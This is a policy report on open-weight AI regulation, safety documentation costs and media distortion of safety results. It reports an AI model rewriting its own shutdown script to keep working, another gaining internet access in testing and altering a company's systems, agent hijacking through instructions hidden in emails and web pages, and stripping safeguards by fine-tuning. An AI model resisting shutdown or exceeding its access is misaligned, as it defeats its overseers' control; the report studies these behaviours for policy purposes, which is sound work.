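California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. It has no exemption for open models. The law (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so publishing weights counts as deployment.

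By the time it deploys a new model, the developer must publish a transparency report with a way to contact it and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions, none of which requires testing the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent of any outside evaluators' involvement. A developer can put the report's contents in a model card. It must describe and justify anything it redacts, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

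SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The definition excludes information that is already publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained model adaptable to many tasks). A developer can therefore discount information its model provides if the same facts are in a textbook, but not because a rival's chatbot also provides them. Developers often compare their models with rivals' models when they argue that a release adds little marginal risk.

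New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it requires similar public reports and frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also disclose their ownership to the state and help fund the Act's administration. Smaller developers of covered models must publish a transparency report, but the Act's penalties are aimed at large developers.

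New York is still building the means to enforce the RAISE Act. Its AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration on 10 November, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

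Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Both states exempt these reports from public records law, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) criticises New York's secrecy. California will publish anonymised totals each year. Someone running a downloaded model may therefore never learn that its developer reported an incident involving the same weights, unless the developer also updates the model card.

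### One model, two licences, two training runs

Suppose a developer with $200 million in annual revenue plans to publish Larkspur-500B in the EU, California and New York in January 2027. It is choosing between Apache 2.0 and a custom licence that requires companies with over 100 million monthly users to buy separate permission. It must also decide whether to train the model's 500 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens, which would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or on 40 trillion, which would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶.

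| Duty | Apache 2.0, smaller run | Custom licence, smaller run | Either licence, larger run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU information for companies building on the model | No, but the exemption requires public usage information | Yes | Yes |
| EU copyright policy and public training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU systemic-risk assessment and incident reports | No | No | Yes, unless the company rebuts the presumption |
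| Public transparency report in California and New York | No | No | Yes |
| Public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments in both states | No | No | No, because revenue is below $500 million |

The licence affects the company's obligations only for the smaller run. A middle option, training on 10 trillion tokens, would take 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The model would then be presumed to have systemic risk under European law, but the company would have no obligations for it under either state law. Even with the larger run, the company would not have to publish any safety results in the United States unless its revenue tripled, which would not change the model's dangers.

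### The US federal review

The US government began a voluntary safety review of advanced models in 2026 and has disclosed little about how it works. In August, Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excludes open-weight models. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which opposed officials' suggestions that the government might restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban would be a bad idea but thinks excluding open-weight models from the review goes too far.

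Meta's Muse Spark models show why the exclusion is hard to defend. During cybersecurity testing, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy points out that planning to publish the weights does not make the new model less likely to do the same.

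Reviewers could test open-weight models with their safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to opponents who say that reviewing safeguards is pointless when users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or training another model on their answers. That understates the difference, since the provider of a closed model can still close those users' accounts.

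MacCarthy would ban dangerous models that fail review, because a review has little force if developers can ignore a bad result. Critics object that the weights would spread worldwide within minutes and that only law-abiding Americans would obey. MacCarthy responds that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which US law can reach. This argument is good for the largest models, which need expensive hardware, but much weaker for models that fit on a laptop and weaker still for foreign hosts. MacCarthy sees cooperation with China as the remedy for foreign hosts. Reviewing a model before anyone downloads it would avoid much of the problem, at least for developers willing to wait.

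### China

China's main rules, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, cover services offered to the public in China, whether the underlying model is open or closed. Özcan and colleagues describe the Measures as focused on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to testing for unexpected behaviour in advanced models. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how such services should check training data and test answers for prohibited content and similar problems. Neither requires a developer to publish a risk assessment when it uploads weights. Export rules can limit which AI technologies leave the country, but they give foreign users no information about a model's safety.

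The Chinese government can stop a release, so Webster (2026) infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models bring Chinese companies attention and customers abroad, and officials may expect American developers, whose models are about six months ahead, to run into new dangers first. Webster thinks a serious cyberattack or biological incident could change the policy, though officials might respond by requiring safeguards in training instead of banning open weights. For now, foreign users depend on what Chinese developers disclose voluntarily or under other countries' laws.

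### Should open models be exempt?

The AI Act justifies its exemption for open models on the grounds that they contribute to research and economic growth, and that publishing the weights, architecture and usage information already provides a high level of transparency. Another reason for the exemption is the burden of paperwork on small developers. Outsiders can also test an open model themselves, so a missing document does less harm than it would for a closed one.

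The transparency of open weights does not fully justify the exemption. The Commission comes close to acknowledging this in its guidelines, which keep the training summary compulsory because open weights reveal little about the training data. Open weights reveal equally little about which tests the developer ran, which ones the model failed and what the developer changed as a result. The exemption removes the requirement for technical documentation, which would include this information. A company building a medical product on an exempt model also loses its right to information about the model's limitations beyond what the developer has published. It can test the model itself, but other companies using the model may each have to pay for the same tests.

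Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on demonstrated safety, with stricter conditions for more capable models. The EU's arrangement already resembles this, since models with systemic risk lose the exemption. Below that threshold, a blanket exemption is reasonable for weak models but too generous for those just under it. The Commission could keep the exemption but also ask developers to include in the public usage information the safety tests they ran and the results, or a one-sentence statement that they ran none.

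All of this depends on the threshold being in the right place.

### Do compute thresholds track risk?

A compute threshold is easy to apply. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test, and more computing power tends to produce more capable models. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true value, but it calls compute an "imperfect proxy". According to SB 53's own findings, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day also pose catastrophic risks.

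DeepSeek's R1 shows how imperfect the proxy can be. In early 2025 it was one of the most capable open-weight models in the world, comparable to a leading closed OpenAI model. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, which it reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time, and only those count in the formula, so training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. R1's extra training was probably far too small to bring the total up to the threshold, so R1 would not have been presumed to pose systemic risk.

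The threshold can also cover too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ operations, a threshold based on 2023 technology. Many of them will be far less advanced than the leading models by then. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) had, however, listed a review among the Commission's plans for the year. California must consider updating its definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

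Raising the threshold would exempt the weaker models, but it would also exempt more strong models like R1. Distillation makes this worse because the Commission does not count the computing power used to train the model being imitated, so a small model can gain a good deal of a large one's ability while its counted computing power stays low.

Modified models are the biggest gap in the documentation rules for open weights. Someone who changes a model normally takes on the EU's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Larkspur-8B, that is about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. If the legal software firm's 20,000 contracts averaged 10,000 tokens each, its fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/20,000 of the threshold. But even brief, harmless fine-tuning undid much of Larkspur's safety training. The rule sensibly spares thousands of small developers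 from duties meant for large ones, but it also misses changes that remove safeguards, because they take so little compute.

Tse and colleagues would set a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, but the compute thresholds in the EU and California are the same for both.

Compute therefore helps identify models that need a closer look, but low compute is a poor reason to exempt a model from scrutiny. Regulators could ask developers that plan to publish weights for a short capability test, with refusals removed, if the model's compute is within a factor of ten of the threshold. This would have covered R1. The Commission can already designate a dangerous model below the threshold, but it may not know about the danger until people have downloaded the weights.

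## Why safety documentation is underfunded

The law leaves most developers of open-weight models to decide how much they spend on testing and documentation. There is an economic argument that they will spend too little, and it has five premises:

- Good documentation costs staff time, computing power and delay.
- Most of the benefit goes to people other than the developer.
- Free weights bring in little direct revenue to pay for the work.
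- Hosting platforms rarely require it.
- Rivals release their models without waiting.

Suppose a thorough safety test of Larkspur-8B, the invented model from earlier sections, costs $50,000. It saves 40 companies $5,000 each in testing of their own and brings the developer $10,000 in extra business. The test is worth $210,000 to everyone together, but the developer loses $40,000 by paying for it. A developer that looks only at its own accounts will skip any test for which

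*developer's benefit < cost < everyone's benefit*

Documentation is underfunded, in this sense, when developers skip such work. How often they do so depends on how well the five premises hold.

### What the work costs

Automated tests cost very little to run on an open-weight model. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, cost $1.57 to run on DeepSeek-R1 and $197.14 on OpenAI's closed GPT-4.5 at April 2025 prices. GAIA Level 3, a set of long tasks for AI assistants, cost $9.37 on DeepSeek-R1 and $1,265.02 on GPT-4.5.

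Tests in which a model works by itself for many steps are far more expensive. *AutoformBench* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, tested nine models on 341 tasks each for $125,606, or about $14,000 per model. Failed attempts accounted for 61.8% of that cost. They probably also make tests of dangerous abilities expensive, because evaluators most need to watch the tasks that models cannot quite do yet. Even modest bills strain university groups. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a team that spent $5,000 testing how well GPT-4 handled long texts.

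People cost more than computing. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest version of the EU rules then under negotiation, for a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train. It assumed that two professional red-teamers and three legal and operations staff would work full-time for three months at San Francisco salaries, costing €362,500. An outside evaluation would add €101,162. Technical documentation and a quality management system would add another €360,000, of which only about €20,000 to €30,000 would be for writing the documentation.

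The most expensive evidence comes from uplift trials, in which researchers compare what people can do with and without an AI model. METR (2026) published an organiser's account of one by the research group Active Site. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in work such as rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence, some with AI and others with only the internet. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year. AI made no significant difference to how many people completed all three core tasks. This surprised most experts, because models were already outscoring specialists on written biology questions, and cheaper tests like those would have left the experts too worried if they had been the only evidence.

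*How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, reports an official Californian estimate of $56.40 an hour for office work. The state made the estimate for privacy assessments and allowed each firm 120 hours. The table applies the hourly rate to a short model card, on the assumption that writing one takes two working days.

| | Short card for a fine-tuned model | Full assessment of a much stronger model |
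|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Three benchmarks, about $12 | Long agent tests, about $14,000 each |
| Staff | Two days, about $900 | Five people for three months, about €360,000 |
| Outside evaluation | None | About €100,000 |
| Documentation and quality system | Included in the two days | About €360,000 |
| Uplift trial | None | $1.9 million, if the developer pays for its own |

Hiring a professional red-teamer for two days to write the short card would cost about €3,300. The full assessment would still cost hundreds of times as much, even without a trial or the kind of worst-case fine-tuning OpenAI did on gpt-oss.

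Whether €0.8 million is a lot depends on what the model cost. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, puts compliance at 1.34% of the investment in a model of this size and 0.07% for one trained with a hundred times the computing power. But it counts the full price of the chips and a year of salaries as investment. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 used only about $5.5 million of processor time, though it took over three times as many operations as the smaller of those models. The same compliance work would cost roughly 15% of that amount. Because the $5.5 million excludes salaries, the true share for a company like DeepSeek is probably between the 1.34% and 15% estimates. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which argues for automating compliance, cites estimates of up to 17% of an AI system's cost and up to €400,000 for some types of system,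 but those figures cover finished systems, not the release of weights.

Cost can therefore explain why small developers omit full assessments, but not why anyone omits a short model card or why a rich company omits a full assessment.

Lack of time may be a bigger obstacle than money. According to METR, companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while Active Site was running its trial. The organiser proposes separate trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. This would suit closed models, whose developers can tighten safeguards afterwards, but the organiser accepts that it doesn't work for releases that can't be reversed. Such trials might still help with open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by months. A trial of a closed model with its refusals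 removed could finish before an open-weight model of similar ability was ready, and the open-weight model's developer could then cite the result.

### Do the other premises hold?

Good documentation saves work for companies that build on the model, and it may protect people who have never heard of it, but the developer gets little in return. Earlier evidence that better model cards attract downloads was weak, and popularity did not predict documentation among the most-used models. However, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies of practitioners, describes teams that keep internal databases of model failures to understand their own systems. Some employers have also included documentation in staff performance targets, so at least some companies think it is worth funding.

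It is less clear that free weights bring in too little money to fund safety documentation. Stanford HAI found that Chinese developers had various strategies for making money from open models, but considered the long-term viability of these strategies uncertain. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* noted that Chinese companies had recently been moving away from open release. DeepSeek went against this trend with V4, publishing the weights under the MIT licence while also offering the model through its own website, app and API. Free weights can advertise a hosted service in this way. A company that spends millions of dollars training a model to give away has also already decided that the expense is worthwhile, and it could include testing in the same budget. Lack of revenue better explains why documentation is underfunded among volunteers, who made most of the models on Hugging Face.

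Hugging Face does not require a model card, and Chakraborti and colleagues note that a model without one has a blank page. But platforms can influence documentation without requiring it. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found only 24 models with explicit model cards on all of GitHub, whereas nearly all of Hugging Face's 500 most popular models had a card in January 2026. The counts cover different sites and years, but Hugging Face's template and its display of the card on the model's front page probably helped. These features have been much less effective at getting developers to test their models.

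When a company delays a release for safety work, its rivals often don't wait. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, points out that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Even so, gpt-oss went on to reach millions of downloads a month. 刘 reports that Anthropic recently postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. Competition makes waiting harder, but companies can still choose to do it, and a model card that takes two days to write hardly delays a release.

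### Why developers leave sections out

For *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025), Tang, Li and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States and the EU who had documented generative models on open platforms. Most had fine-tuned or compressed other people's models. The researchers recruited some participants through personal contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of which reasons exist than of how common each is.

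Several developers doubted that anyone read the safety sections. One had documented ethical issues at length and never received a comment on them. Another, whose team had removed material from its training data at the owners' request and attacked its own model to find weaknesses, said users "don't find it necessary" to have a section on bias and limitations. A third said that users skipped the model card and asked questions on Discord, a chat service.

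Money would not solve some of the other problems. The interviews give some support to each of four alternatives to a simple shortage of funds as the explanation.

Legal exposure is a good explanation for vague descriptions of training data, but not for missing safety tests. One developer had trained on copyrighted material and worried about the consequences of distributing it. Developers in this position often report a dataset's size but withhold details that might reveal a violation. Legal pressure can also lead to more disclosure. One developer relied on company lawyers to identify ways people might misuse a model, and DeepSeek explains in its V4 model card how it tries to keep personal information out of its training data.

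A developer asked why anyone would "want to share their weaknesses". This concern about reputation is rational, because a model whose card lists failures can look worse than an untested rival. It would lead a company to hide results even if it had paid for excellent tests.

**Lack of agreed methods.** One participant called bias and toxicity "way too hard" to document because they vary between cultures. Another, who made a model for writing stories, could find no good benchmark for storytelling. Tang and colleagues agree that these qualities are hard to judge but cite research that has measured toxicity across cultures. The excuse is even weaker for basic safety tests, because a developer can already count how often a model helps with fraud before and after fine-tuning.

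An engineer at a company that makes small, efficient models believed it was technically possible to measure bias and false statements, but the company had given this work lower priority than efficiency because efficiency helps sell models.

The figures from Chakraborti and colleagues also suggest that low priority is one reason companies leave risks undocumented. Among the leaderboard models they examined, company models had about 81% lower odds of documented risks than models made by individuals, after adjustment for team size and other factors. An increase of one standard deviation in team size, on a logarithmic scale, was associated with nearly triple the odds. Neither figure is precise, because few of the models had any risk documentation.

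Two of the teams that Tang and colleagues studied show what dedicated staff can add to documentation. At one, an ethics team tested the model and helped write the section on risks, the only part of the model card that the developers had not written by themselves. At the other, an academic group, the developers tested the model informally and had nobody trained to measure its failures, so they could write only that such models tend to make things up. The same group documented its environmental impact thoroughly because one member had taken charge of it.

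### DeepSeek V3.2

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), presents the model as an advance for open language models. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the model's system card. DeepSeek described V3.2 as competitive with the leading American models but slightly behind them. Hashim thought it was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, and he acknowledged that DeepSeek might have tested it and kept the results private. The case therefore shows only that DeepSeek did not publish safety results.

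Cost is an unlikely reason for DeepSeek to have published nothing. Anyone could run a basic hacking test on an earlier DeepSeek model for under two dollars. DeepSeek's researchers had also published safety results for R1, with and without guardrails, only three months earlier, so the company had the methods and the staff. Low priority and a preference for privacy are both more plausible reasons. DeepSeek also had little reason to fear comparison with other leading Chinese companies, which SemiAnalysis later found rarely published safety results.

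If DeepSeek did skip the tests, Hashim considered the decision "extremely irresponsible", because nobody can take back open weights that turn out to be dangerous. The omission could also let American companies argue that if dangerous models are going to exist anyway, one more makes little difference. Hashim thought it strengthened the case for restricting China's access to advanced chips. That would hurt all Chinese developers, including any that had published careful tests, so each company bears only part of the harm caused by its own failure to publish tests.

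A year later, DeepSeek introduced a policy requiring tests without guardrails before every open-weight release. ChinaTechNews notes that this came about a week after Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script during testing. Outside attention may have played a part, but DeepSeek had commissioned that assessment, and its staff probably needed more than a week to prepare the policy's 12-page summary. European rules on systemic risk, enforceable since August, may also have influenced the policy. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

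### Where underfunding is shown and where it is inferred

The clearest evidence of underfunding comes from small teams. The academic group lacked people who could test its model properly, and a $5,000 benchmark is a serious expense for many university researchers. According to METR's account, trials like Active Site's should have started earlier, and were delayed more by a shortage of skilled people, especially people who can run a large study, than by a lack of money.

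For large companies, underfunding is mostly inferred from thin documents. RAND's review found that most open-weight model families met none of its testing approaches, but it did not measure what the developers spent. A thin document can mean that a company ran no tests, ran good tests and hid them, or ran weak tests at great expense. If a company can afford to train a leading model but doesn't test it, its safety testing is more accurately described as neglected than underfunded.

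Developers could replace this guesswork with one line on each model card, such as "Safety testing took two people nine days and $400 of computing." Readers would still need to judge the quality of the tests, but they could tell a small team that did its best from a large company that barely tried.

### Who could pay, and who could insist

Hosting platforms could make a short card a condition of listing a model. They could also make the card easier to write with a tool like DocML, which prompts data scientists to document a model while they build it (*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation*). But requiring a card for every upload would produce a lot of filler, and practitioners already worry that documentation will become a box-ticking exercise. Chakraborti and colleagues found that only 5.46% of usable projects on Hugging Face, or about 25,000, had any application built on them there.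 A platform could accept uploads freely and demand test results only once people start building on a model. That would be reasonable for hobby projects but too late for the strongest models, whose weights people would already have copied.

Charities and governments can pay for tests that anyone may use. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,946,250 to the non-profit FutureHouse for benchmarks of biological research skills. FutureHouse then created LAB-Bench, which includes the ProtocolQA questions that OpenAI used to test gpt-oss. A public test saves a small developer most of the cost of designing its own, but developers don't have to run it or publish a bad score. A single grant is also not enough, because models seem to beat most benchmarks within months, according to METR.

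Sharing evaluators would spread the cost of larger studies across developers. Most of the cost of an uplift trial is fixed, and METR describes adding another model as straightforward once the participants are in place. If four developers split the $1.9 million, each would pay $475,000. The actual saving would be smaller because each additional model needs enough participants of its own for a reliable comparison.

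A common fund would also make evaluators more independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that fixing a fee regardless of the results is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for further work or access. Letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. Financial auditors' independence can be questioned when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees, and AI auditors would struggle to stay under that limit because there are so few leading companies to serve. If the fund chose and paid the evaluator, no single developer could dismiss it. Taxpayers already fund one shared evaluator, CAISI, but it published its DeepSeek V4 results only after the model's release.

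Legal duties that scale with a model's capability most directly address the problem of impatient rivals, because when all competitors must run a test, none can get ahead by skipping it. Mougán and colleagues use three hacking tests to illustrate such duties. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, points the model to the relevant code, so a model that fails is unlikely to find and exploit flaws in realistic conditions. If the model does well, a regulator could require BountyBench, which is closer to professional security work, and then CyberGym, which covers more flaws but appears to cost the most.

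Mougán and colleagues would also consider the developer's size and whether it created its own constraints. A company that allows only three days for testing before a launch could not use lack of time as an excuse. Mougán and colleagues admit that there is no agreed method for weighing the information from a test against its burden, so regulators would have to use their judgement.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends using computing power and development cost to trigger such duties, because there may be no better proxy until governments can evaluate models well. It argues that procedural duties, such as registering a model, often have little downside. That is convincing for a form that takes an afternoon, but a regulator should have better evidence of danger before demanding an assessment that costs €0.8 million. A cheap capability test could provide that evidence.

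Buyers can also insist on evidence. The engineer whose company put efficiency first told Tang and colleagues that the company tests models much more extensively for paying customers, who want proof that a model will work for them. For its open models, the company reports standard benchmarks and tells users to check the rest themselves. Most people who download free weights have no contract and no payment to withhold. A cloud provider or a large bank has more influence because a developer may badly want it to adopt the model. If it gets the test results privately, other users still won't have them, so it should ask the developer to publish them on the model card.

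## What policymakers and the public learn from a release

A large bank can ask for test results before it adopts a model, but most people form their opinion of a model from news coverage. A minister may rely on a briefing whose author read only the press release. At each step, the writer shortens the source and can easily cut the details that make a safety result meaningful.

Larkspur-8B, the invented model from earlier sections, helped with far more fraud requests after brief fine-tuning on harmless data. Here is how the description of that result could change on its way to a policymaker.

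| Stage | What the writer puts | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | After fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless questions, version 1.2 helped with 142 of 200 direct fraud requests in English (71%; 95% confidence interval 64% to 77%), up from 4% | Nothing |
| Summary | After fine-tuning, the model helped with 71% of fraud requests | The original 4%, the margin of error and the language |
| Press release | Tests show that the model helps with 71% of fraud requests | The fine-tuning |
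| Headline | AI model helps fraudsters 71% of the time | The fact that this was a test |
| Policy paper | Open-source AI models assist with most fraud | The number, and the fact that testers examined only one model |

Each writer in this chain made a small cut, and those cuts were enough to produce the errors without anyone having to lie. If the summary had instead kept the 4% and dropped the 71%, the policy paper might have made the opposite error and called open models safe against fraud.

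### Four ways to distort a result

Writers often report a comparison but leave out one side. The headline of an October 2026 CBS News article, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, doesn't specify what the models are more vulnerable than, or to what kind of manipulation. Open-weight models are clearly more exposed than closed ones to fine-tuning by strangers, but which is more vulnerable to trick prompts varies from model to model. The article opens with the misuse of Claude, a closed model. A missing comparison can also hide progress. AsiaOne ran a story about DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash under a headline about "safety gaps", but according to the story's first sentence, the model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions.

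Leaving out a test condition can distort how readers understand a result more than any other omission. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026), a post on a web-hosting company's blog, covers the same tests. Its headline gives only the 39% rate at which the model disabled its own shutdown after a bare shutdown warning. The post's opening summary adds that the rate was about 2% when the model was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. An engineer who saw only the headline might reject the model without learning that a single instruction prevented most of the problem in these tests.

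Summarizing a range of results as a single conclusion tends to hide the uncertainty. V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points under attack, and a photo caption in Le Monde Informatique said its protections had lost most of their effectiveness. That may be true in only some domains. If a score starts at 95, a 65-point fall removes about two-thirds of it, but a 40-point fall leaves more than half.

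Finally, a single word can make a model sound more open or safer than it is. Fortune (2026) described open-source models as "also sometimes referred to as 'open weight' models". A reader who takes the terms as synonyms may assume that outsiders can inspect an open-weight model's training data, and a legislator may grant an exemption to models that shouldn't have it. "Safe" can also mislead when a developer means only that the model refused most requests in one test.

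### The 40% shutdown result

An assessment of V4 Pro that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI produced one of the most widely repeated figures about an open-weight model in late 2026. Faisal (2026) describes the test behind it in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*. The researchers put the model in a simulated workplace containing a script that would switch it off once it finished a task. In one run, the model rewrote the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

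Concordia AI's public summary already omits some information. It gives the rate as 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them, but doesn't give the number of cases. With 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 40% would run from about 28% to 54%, while with 1,000 it would run from 37% to 43%. The warning that the model often recognised this kind of test comes well below the figure, in a passage on methodology. The summary also says the model rewrote scripts "to avoid being shut down", which sounds like a motive, although Faisal reports that the researchers caution against reading the behaviour as intent.

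The *South China Morning Post* covered the assessment on 28 November, three days after its publication. Other outlets followed, including the Kyrgyz site K-News with *DeepSeek пыталась сорвать свое отключение в 40% тестов* (2026) and a Taiwanese news service with a longer account, *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026).

| Writer or outlet | Headline, translated where necessary | Is "without guardrails" in the headline? | Are both rates in the article? |
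|---|---|---|---|
| Faisal | V4 Pro rewrote its own shutdown script in 40% of safety tests | No | Yes |
| K-News | DeepSeek tried to thwart its own shutdown in 40% of tests | No | Yes |
| 范 | DeepSeek without guardrails: 40% rewrote shutdown script | Yes | Yes |

Two of the three headlines omit the condition, but all three articles include it. 范 kept it in the headline using only three Chinese characters, so lack of space is a weak reason for leaving it out.

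The phrase "40% of safety tests" is also misleading because the 40% refers only to cases within the shutdown test. A reader could reasonably conclude that the model resisted shutdown in about 14 of the 36 evaluations Concordia AI ran. Faisal's article explains that the figure doesn't mean the model would resist 40% of the time in ordinary use.

The 40% figure is more relevant to someone who downloads V4 Pro and adds no protection, while the 12% figure is more relevant to someone who uses it with similar guardrails. A headline with only the 12% would have been just as misleading as one with only the 40%, and more dangerous for people who run the model themselves.

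Faisal adds that 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs showed signs that the model knew it was in a test. If the 40% and 80% figures cover the same runs, at least half of the rewrites occurred in runs with such signs, because only 20% of the runs had none. But the model could have rewritten the script in anywhere from none to all of the runs without such signs. Readers would learn far more about real use from a breakdown of the rewrites by test awareness than from the headline figure.

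Stan asked in a headline whether V4 Pro could escape human control, then reported that its ability to copy itself was limited and that it resisted shutdown "in some tests". That phrase avoids a misleading percentage, but readers can't tell from it whether the resistance was rare or common. Le Monde Informatique, whose readers run company computer systems, began with the jailbreak results, which are probably more useful to them.

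### "12 times more likely"

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best-known finding concerns agent hijacking, in which someone turns an AI agent against its user by hiding malicious instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

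The wording of the finding changed as others repeated it. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) kept two of the important qualifications. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, repeated the figure in June 2026 in the executive summary of *Red Lines*.

| Source | Which DeepSeek model? | How much more likely to follow malicious instructions? |
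|---|---|---|
| NIST press release, September 2025 | Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's "most secure model" | "on average, 12 times more likely than evaluated U.S. frontier models" |
| Axios, October 2025 | DeepSeek's "most secure model" | On average, 12 times, compared with US frontier models |
| *Red Lines* executive summary, June 2026 | "DeepSeek-based agents" | 12 times, compared with "their U.S. counterparts" |

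By the last row, an average result for one 2025 model had become a present-tense statement about DeepSeek agents in general, and DeepSeek had released V4 in the meantime. The executive summary also doesn't mention that the setting was simulated or that the agents were hijacked. Without the hijacking detail, "follow malicious instructions" could also mean that the agents obey criminals who use them. A government worried about criminals would want to limit access to the model, while one worried about hijacking would warn the businesses that use it.

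The original finding was serious, and the shorter version doesn't always exaggerate it. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three models, so the ratio for the others was presumably higher. But even the press release omits the figures readers most need, the two rates behind the ratio. The rates below are hypothetical.

| DeepSeek agents hijacked | US agents hijacked | Ratio | Additional hijackings per 1,000 attacks |
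|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 7% | 12 | 770 |
| 12% | 1% | 12 | 110 |
| 1.2% | 0.1% | 12 | 11 |

A company might reject the model in the top row but accept the one in the bottom row. No rate can exceed 100%, so if 12 is the ratio of two average rates, the average US rate was at most about 8%.

NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, reported another result from the same evaluation much better. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Giving both rates lets readers see that the first is very high and the second is not zero. The ratio is also about 12 here, so the two findings are easy to confuse.

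*Red Lines* urges policymakers to judge Chinese models in absolute terms, by what they can do rather than how far they trail American ones. That is good advice, but one of the findings the summary cites in support of it, "12 times more likely", is a relative figure.

#### What later tests found

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported on a newer Chinese open-weight model. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks and used the most effective ones for each of four malicious tasks, delivering them through emails, calendar events and documents. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

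The GLM-5.2 result does not refute the R1-0528 result, because the models and the tests differ. But it does show that not all Chinese or open-weight models are weak at resisting hijacking. Anyone who quoted the 2025 ratio after July 2026 as evidence about Chinese AI in general was ignoring more recent evidence from the same agency.

CAISI's findings on price also changed. In 2025 it found that one US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. In 2026 it found that V4 cost less than other models of similar capability. Because these products change quickly, anyone who cites such a figure should include its date and the model version.

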